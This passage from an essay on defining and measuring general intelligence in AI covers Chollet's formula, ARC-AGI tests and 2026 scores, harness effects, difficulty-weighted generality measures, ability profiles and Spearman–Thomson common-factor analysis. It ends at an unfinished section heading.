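Built-in knowledge lowers the score on Chollet's measure twice, by raising the priors and by reducing the generalisation difficulty. Oddly, an experienced surgeon who learns a new technique in an afternoon could score lower than a student who needs a year. Chollet sensibly recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, but this is hard to do with a person and a language model.

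Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet says researchers would need to approximate the score. The result also depends on the tasks and values the assessor picks, as Majumdar argues it must. Chollet accepts this. He describes general intelligence as a spectrum within some range of tasks, and thinks aiming for AGI in any absolute sense is unsound.

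### Definitions by adaptation

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) calls a system intelligent if it can adapt to its environment with limited computing resources. General intelligence, in Xu's account, requires adapting to an open environment, where problems have no clear boundaries and the future may not resemble the past.

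Xu writes "limited" instead of "insufficient" so that ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent. He argues that limited knowledge and resources are always insufficient in an open environment. He therefore considers his definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's definition of intelligence.

Under Xu's definition, a calculator is not intelligent, and neither is a program that solves hard problems by trying every possibility, but a microbe might be if it can learn. Xu also rejects breadth alone, for much the same reason as in the bundle argument.

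Wang and Xu include scarce resources in their definitions of intelligence. Chollet's formula counts only information, though he mentions that it could also count computing time or energy. The limit on resources gives Wang and Xu a second reason to exclude Block's enormous table. But their definitions don't say how quickly a system has to adapt, so a slow learner can qualify.

It is less clear what counts as adapting. Xu says a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but not in use, because it has stopped learning. Yet a language model with fixed parameters can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, and an agent can keep notes on what it has tried. These systems are still adapting if their prompts and notes count as part of them.

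The case of Henry Molaison suggests that general intelligence doesn't require lasting improvement. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests and could solve an unfamiliar problem as long as he kept it in mind. A definition of general intelligence that required lasting improvement would exclude him, which seems wrong.

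### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet published a test along with his 2019 definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, such as colouring in every space that a green line encloses.

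The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early, such as an understanding of objects, counting and simple shapes. They don't require language or facts from school. ARC Prize restricts the tests so that people and machines start with roughly the same knowledge, and a high score reflects learning rather than information developers put in.

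ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules, which often have to be combined or depend on context. *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists about 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 120 "semi-private" ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private puzzles to test companies' models and keeps another set fully private for its contests, in which systems run without internet access.

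ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions. They have to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal might be and plan how to reach it. A player who presses a key and sees a block move can only find out by trying more moves whether the block is a tool, an obstacle or the player's own piece. ARC Prize also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, and keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

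People do well on all three versions. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues found that the average person solved about 64% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles, and nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. For version 2, ARC Prize (2025) kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. About three-quarters of the people who tried a typical puzzle solved it. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game in version 3.

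### Scores up to December 2026

Version 1 of ARC-AGI was difficult for AI for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of the 2020 contest scored 20% and that the best score was only about 34% in early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000 times larger. A contest entry reached 55.5% later that year. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle.

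According to ARC Prize, the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on version 2, at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25%.

The table shows some of the scores that ARC Prize published in 2026. The version 3 scores come from different test setups, so they are not all comparable.

| Month | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
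|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

When version 3 launched, even the top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Only about six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

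### The software around the model

Much of the rise in version 3 scores came from changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

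ARC Prize replied that a standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies. It now reports scores from both its standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, and a "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% for $26,098 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
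| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The choice of harness can matter more than how long a model thinks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness.

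The adapter scores still seem a fair measure of whether the whole system can cope with unfamiliar games. A memory of one's own reasoning contains no information about the games, and human players have one too. Scores from a harness that engineers had adjusted for these games would be a less fair measure, because the engineers would have done some of the problem-solving. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% with an agent system it describes as general-purpose, but anyone can study those games beforehand.

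ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that version 3 has a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Degrees of novelty

No task is completely new. The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain objects that move, collide and change colour, and people would also fail at a game with nothing familiar in it. Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles, so only the rules that combine them are new. A critic can therefore argue that the novelty requirement is too vague to separate general systems from narrow ones.

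Even a small change to a task is often enough to reveal that a system is a bundle of narrow skills. If pawns could also move sideways, a chess player would adapt within minutes, but an ordinary chess engine would keep playing by the old rules until someone rewrote it. An assessor could start with changes like this, move on to new board games and then to new kinds of work, and record where each system fails. This gives a degree of generality, which is all Chollet thinks possible, rather than a yes-or-no answer.

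The difficulty is greater for language models, because an unpublished puzzle may still closely resemble thousands in their training text.

### Training for a known format

Developers can prepare for a test without seeing the hidden questions. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles from version 1 of ARC, which ARC Prize publishes for that purpose. Newer models also seem familiar with the format. Language models often receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), models that had trained on ARC data used the correct colours without being told which number meant which. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of contamination, in which knowledge from training helps a model even with puzzles it has never seen.

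A model could learn a method for solving ARC puzzles and nothing else, just as the networks trained on hidden lists learned only to fit lines.

The drop from version 2 to version 3 fits that worry. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were about two points apart on version 2, but on version 3 one scored 72.4% and the other 2.6%. The drop could also have a less damaging explanation, because version 3 requires memory and exploration, which the puzzles hardly test, and the standard harness gave GPT-5.6 very little memory.

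One defence of the tests is that a model can know the format without knowing the rules of a hidden game. Chollet also said when version 3 came out that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, so he chose this reading of the scores in advance.

Scores are probably most informative when a test format has just appeared and developers haven't had time to prepare for it. By that standard, the March 2026 models did very badly. Nobody can now give the December 2026 models the same test, because the format is no longer new. ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

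### Specialised puzzle solvers

Some systems that can do little except ARC puzzles score surprisingly well on them. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on version 1 and 7% on version 2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors to help. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69%.

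An engineer could add any of these to a bundle as one more solver. The bundle would then pass some tests of novelty, but it would be no better than before at tasks that don't involve coloured grids.

These scores are still far below the best ones, and at least one of the leading contest entries is not a narrow program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on version 2 and 75.56 on version 3. It was built for the contest, but it uses an openly available language model that can write code. In version 3, its agents use short series of moves to test guesses about a game, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Its parameters never change in response to the test games. This looks like a general model with specialised tools, so it doesn't show that a purely specialised solver could do as well. But chess programs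 also had low scores once, and a better specialised solver may still appear.

The line between specialised and general solvers isn't sharp. Case and Danger used AlexNot's approach in a second program that rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business data.

A stronger test would use many unfamiliar formats, so that a solver for coloured grids could earn only a small part of the score. Engineers could not write a solver for each format without knowing the formats in advance. The only obvious way to prepare would be to add a solver that can learn new kinds of task, and it is hard to call a bundle of solvers narrow if it includes one like that.

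### Slow learners

Measuring efficiency creates a different problem. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. A system that could learn any job a person can, but needed fifty times as much practice, would not qualify, yet it seems far more general than any bundle of specialized systems.

Chollet's account can accommodate the case because it separates a system's scope, the set of tasks it can learn, from how efficiently it learns them. The slow learner has a very wide scope and a low score for intelligence. Scope seems more relevant than efficiency to whether a system is general or narrow.

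Slow learning can still limit the tasks a system can handle. A trainee surgeon can't be allowed fifty times the usual number of mistakes, and the shop owner with a broken freezer needs an answer before the food spoils. Where practice is safe and cheap, slowness matters less for a machine than for a person, because many copies of the machine can practice at once. If a person needs a year to learn a job and the system needs fifty, 1,000 copies that pooled their experience could learn it in under three weeks.

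A system may also be efficient with one resource and wasteful with another. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to finish version 3's games, but its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity. But neither figure includes the enormous amount of text that Astra trained on, and under Chollet's formula, any of that text that helps with the games would count as priors.

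## An even profile of abilities

One way to repair the breadth criterion is to require that a system handle new tasks. Another is to require that its abilities be even as well as broad, with no large gaps. A bundle of solvers has a gap wherever its makers left out a solver, so it might play chess like a grandmaster but be unable to count the pieces on the board.

An assessor who looks for gaps doesn't need to know what the system or its makers have seen before, which is often the hardest part of testing for novelty. But she must still decide what counts as a gap, because nobody expects a general system to solve every problem, and failing at a very hard task is different from failing at an easy one.

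### Success plotted against difficulty

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that takes difficulty into account. In their view, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, and failing at everything harder does not make it less general.

The assessor first gives each task a difficulty, a number that reflects the resources needed to solve it or how often others fail it. She then plots the system's success rate at each difficulty and calculates four quantities:

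- Capability, C, is the area under the curve.
- D is the average difficulty of the system's successes.
- Spread, S, is √(C × (2D − C)).
- Generality is 1 ÷ S.

If a system solves everything up to difficulty C and nothing above it, the average difficulty of its successes, D, is half of C. Both 2D − C and the spread are then 0. If the system fails some easy tasks and solves the same number of harder ones, D rises and the spread grows.

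The table compares three systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | √(5 × 0) = 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.5 | √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.1 | 0.14 |

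All three are equally capable, but only the first is fully general.

The simple version of the measure can give a weak system a misleadingly high score. Suppose one task in 1,000 at every difficulty is a chess problem, and a chess program solves all of those and nothing else. Its capability is 0.01 and its spread is about 0.32, so its generality is about 3.2, far higher than the score of the system that solves half of everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a normalised version that corrects for this and runs from −1 to 1. On that version, the three systems in the table score 1, 0 and −1, and the chess program scores 0.

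The measure identifies some real programs as narrow. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 computer systems that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series of that kind but failed simple ones with other patterns, so they were very capable but less general than most of the people.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also explain why a system might develop an even profile of abilities. If easy and hard tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, a system with limited resources succeeds more often by covering the easy ones first.

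### A bundle without gaps

The measure depends only on which tasks a system solves, so a bundle of separate solvers can get the highest possible score. A bundle with a solver for every task up to difficulty 5 and none for harder tasks has the same curve as the first system in the table. Its spread is 0, so it counts as fully general.

No real bundle could cover every easy task if the assessor draws tasks from an unlimited supply, but a bundle that covers a known list of tasks has no gaps on that list. Even a chess program is fully general on a list of chess problems if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

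The result also depends on the difficulty scale. If an assessor reversed the scale, so that the easiest tasks became the hardest, the first system in the table would have the third system's profile and go from the most general to the least. If difficulty is measured by how often others fail, someone could also distort the scale by adding many copies of a specialist to the comparison group, which would make its speciality look easy and other tasks look hard.

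One response is to use several scales. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate tasks on 18 scales for different kinds of demand and use these scales to build ability profiles for 15 language models. The ratings predicted success on individual problems well, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. A profile like this can show an assessor where a system is likely to fail, but not how many weak points a system can have and still count as general.

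### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* divides intelligence into ten abilities and compares a system with a well-educated adult in each. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
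|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
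| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. A tester might check this kind of memory by asking the model to recall a shopping list mentioned earlier in the day. The paper's term for such an uneven profile is "jagged".

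It also warns of "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, people give a model an enormous prompt with everything it needs to know because it can't remember anything between days, or connect it to a search engine because its own recall is unreliable. The paper argues that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. But people also use notebooks and libraries, and few would call their intelligence an illusion for that reason.

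A high total score can hide a serious gap. A system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, so the paper recommends publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

A bundle of specialised programs could also get a high total, because such programs can transcribe speech, do arithmetic and read quickly. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, breadth in this score means coverage of different domains, not the ability to generalise to new conditions. A bundle with full marks for eight abilities and none for on-the-spot reasoning or long-term memory storage would score 80%, well above GPT-5. It would still fall short of the 100% needed for AGI, but only because it can't solve new problems or retain new information, and a test of novelty would exclude it for much the same reason.

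There seem to be no official scores for newer models. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November 2026 paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, still uses the 2025 figures. GPT-5's profile is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, at least for on-the-spot reasoning, because that category includes the kind of puzzle found in ARC-AGI, where scores have risen sharply since.

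### Averages that penalise weak abilities

A plain average allows a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence instead requires adequate ability in every essential area. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

A(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores for n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak scores more influence. The formula is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

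Suppose a system scores 100 in one ability and 25 in another. Its average, A(p), is 62.5 when p is 1, 50 when p is 0 and 40 when p is −1. A system that scores 62.5 in both abilities averages 62.5 for every p. Fourati's final score is the average of A(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, so an uneven system gets a lower final score than an even one with the same arithmetic mean.

On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 falls from 58%, which is Fourati's figure for its plain average, to 24%.

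These numbers depend on some fairly arbitrary choices. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would give 8%. The range of p is also a choice, and a range with more negative values would penalise gaps more heavily.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's 18% score on ARC-AGI-2. But the 24% and 18% figures measure different things, so their similarity is weak evidence that either one measures generality.

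### Levels of performance and generality

An uneven system can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which makes it hard to rate with a single number. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, deal with this by rating performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their levels of performance:

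| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| Competent | Better than 50% of skilled adults |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To be general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. AlphaGo reaches the virtuoso level, but only as a narrow system.

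This is less strict than requiring an even profile, because a system can do most tasks well and still be hopeless at the rest. It also leaves open whether a bundle that can't learn new skills could count as general. If learning is compulsory, the bundle is narrow no matter how many tasks it has mastered, but if learning is only one task among many, the bundle could qualify by doing most of the others.

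The comparison with skilled adults makes the higher levels very demanding. Todd defends the comparison in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. But probably no single person can do most non-physical tasks as well as the typical accountant, translator or lawyer does their own work. So a person would not reach the competent level of AGI, even though people are the usual example of general intelligence.

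According to Todd, even the paper's 2025 update rates then-current systems as emerging AGI. The update predates the models of 2026, about which experts disagree. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

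### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence about gaps comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the four in each group differ only in details such as names or colours.

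Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. They calculated how often a model answered correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The table shows the top five models and three others.

| Model | Single tries | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
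| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single tries, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistent.

Some of this drop occurs because a small chance of error adds up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right in about 70% of groups. It did so in 92.4% because it failed the same few questions nearly every time and almost never failed the others, so its gaps are real but very small. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model always failed and half to questions it failed only sometimes.

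About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning did little to help with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

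In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question. For example, it might give the standard solution to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the riddle so that the solution no longer worked. This looks more like retrieving a stored answer than solving a problem.

To expose weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. The exam therefore shows that leading models fail some easy tasks, but it doesn't measure how often users run into these failures.

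A slightly older generation of models looked much more even in a test from May 2026. *GIM* scored models in seven categories of thinking and found "broad stability rather than sharp per-category specialization", with strong models doing well in most categories. However, it combines several abilities in each question and categorizes the question by the main one. Mixing abilities would tend to smooth out a profile, because a weakness in one ability would lower the scores in several categories.

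### Whether gaps show narrowness

People's abilities are uneven as well. When Kelly and colleagues tested their questions on people, accuracy was lowest for mathematics and rule-following (76%) and for reasoning and language (77%), and highest for vision (84%). The models had the opposite pattern, from 98% for mathematics and rule-following down to 83% for vision. The people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the scores is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, those people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of −0.64.

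AI models' abilities look uneven partly because difficulty for people is the standard. If an assessor ranked these categories by how hard they are for models, people's abilities would look uneven too.

People can perform unevenly even on a single kind of task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes, and about 13% of the people failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

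Some standards of evenness would exclude most people. In the framework of Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median in even one of ten faculties has a significant cognitive weakness. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be. Burnell and colleagues could reply that they are testing whether a system can match the generality of the human species, not that of one person. That is a reasonable goal, but a system could fall short of it and still be as general as any individual.

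*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not AGIs, because they are general only within the domains that humans can learn. If so, a system can be quite general and still have limits.

A large gap in a central ability doesn't always make a mind narrow either. A blind adult with full marks for every ability in the AGI score except visual processing would total 90%, which Fourati's measure would reduce to about 38%. The bundle with no on-the-spot reasoning or long-term memory storage would fall from 80% to about 28%. The two would be only ten points apart, although the blind adult can learn almost any subject and the bundle can't learn anything.

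An even profile is therefore neither necessary for generality nor enough to establish it. It could still be useful evidence, since real bundles of solvers are likely to have gaps. But this evidence weakens once developers add a solver for each gap that a test reveals.

The pattern of a model's failures may be more informative than their number. A bundle with no program for counting objects would fail all four versions of a counting question every time. Yet each of the top 12 models in Humanity's First Exam could answer at least one version in nearly every group, and when a model failed in a group, it usually failed only one of the four versions. These failures don't look like the result of missing programs, but they could come from either a general ability to count that sometimes breaks down or many separate tricks that each work on only some pictures.

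## A common factor behind the scores

Psychologists usually look for general intelligence by comparing many people, not by looking for gaps in one person's abilities. If people who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others, their scores may have a shared cause. Someone could argue that bundles of separate AI programs would not show this pattern, because improving a bundle's chess program would not improve its translation program.

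A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. A common factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

### Spearman's school marks

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in *General Intelligence* (1904). He compared boys' results in four school subjects, their scores on a test of how well they could tell musical notes apart, and ratings of their musical talent.

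| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | 0.75 |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.67 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive, even between mathematics and music. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.

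The last column comes from fitting a single factor to Spearman's table with a modern method. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor explains everything the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loadings for English and for telling notes apart are 0.80 and 0.67, and their product, 0.54, matches the table. For mathematics and music, the product is 0.49 and the actual correlation is 0.51. A computer adjusts the six loadings until their products match the table's fifteen correlations as closely as possible, and here the match is close.

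Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (how much its scores differ between people) that the factor accounts for. The average share across the six tests is 63%. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and it also predicts school results, income and health.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The size of the first component depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is:

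(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five tests and correlations of 0.5, the share is 60%. With five unrelated tests it is still 20%.

This arithmetic doesn't show what the factor is. It might be a real ability that causes people to do well on all the tests, or it might only summarise their scores, as a price index summarises prices without causing them.

### Thomson's explanation

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that the correlations between test scores could be explained without a general ability. In his view, each test uses many small, independent abilities, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them. He called Spearman's factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon", as Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of Gs*.

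Suppose there are only six small abilities, A to F, and being good at one has nothing to do with being good at another. Four tests use them as follows, and a person's score on each test is the sum of the three abilities it uses:

| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Each test draws on three abilities, and any two tests share exactly one. If the abilities all vary equally, every correlation between tests is 1/3. A single factor with a loading of 0.58 on each test reproduces these correlations perfectly, even though no ability contributes to more than two tests. The first principal component accounts for 50% of the variance, about as much as in people.

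This example is unusually neat, but Thomson showed that random overlap has the same effect on average. If one test uses 64% of a large pool of abilities and another uses 25%, they will have about 16% of the pool in common, and the expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.25), or 0.4. Spearman's model also predicts 0.4 for tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, since it multiplies the two loadings, so the correlations can't show which model is right.

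Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to explain away. In Thomson's random model, each small ability can help with any test, so Tredoux counts each one as a piece of general ability. That criticism seems fair for the random model, but not for the example with six abilities, where each helps with only two tests. Tredoux also points out that complex problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to organise the work. Thomson's model leaves this out, much as the bundle argument barely covers the selector.

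*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* is more sympathetic to Thomson. It notes that the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but that such tests appear impossible to develop. Even a mathematics exam requires reading and concentration.

Thomson's explanation applies to AI. If the six abilities were six narrow programs, and companies sold bundles containing better or worse versions of each, the bundles' scores would have a common factor too.

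### Bundles on faster computers

A bundle could show a common factor even if each test used a completely different program. In a footnote to his MIRI article, Muehlhauser imagined comparing several copies of his Kludge AI that ran basically the same software with different amounts of computing power. The table gives invented scores for a bundle of three programs that each do better with more time to search.

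| Computer's speed | Chess | Go | Timetabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 65 |

Each doubling of the computer's speed adds 10 points in chess, 5 in Go and 15 in timetabling. The correlations between the three scores are therefore all exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all of the variance, far more than in people. The factor is real, since it measures the computer's speed. But the programs share no knowledge or methods, and none of them could learn a fourth task.

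Muehlhauser warned against taking the comparison with people too far, since people with higher IQs don't have much larger brains. His example still shows that a common factor doesn't rule out a bundle.

The scores of general systems can also lack a common factor. Suppose a company makes 1,000 copies of a system that can learn any of ten subjects, and trains 100 copies in each. Every copy becomes an expert in its own subject and knows nothing about the other nine. The correlation between scores in any two subjects is then about −0.11, although every copy could have learned any of them.

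A common factor describes differences between the systems in a group, not how uniform a single system's abilities are. Hernández-Orallo (2019) stresses in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the factor depends on both the tests and the group taking them.

### From game programs to language models

Hernández-Orallo looked for a common factor in 23 programs from a 2015 video game competition. The organisers kept the games secret beforehand to encourage general methods. He treated five levels of each of 49 games as separate tasks, 245 in all. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and one factor accounted for 22% of the variance. Programs that did well at some games were only slightly more likely to do well at others, so he concluded that even the best programs were not really general-purpose players.

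Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They suggest that this factor may be stronger than in people partly because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring. They did not call the factor artificial general intelligence, because their benchmarks covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test, which would include spatial problems.

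*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. The scores also fit the nearly opposite reading, that the factor is a sign of general ability.

### Whether the factor is weakening

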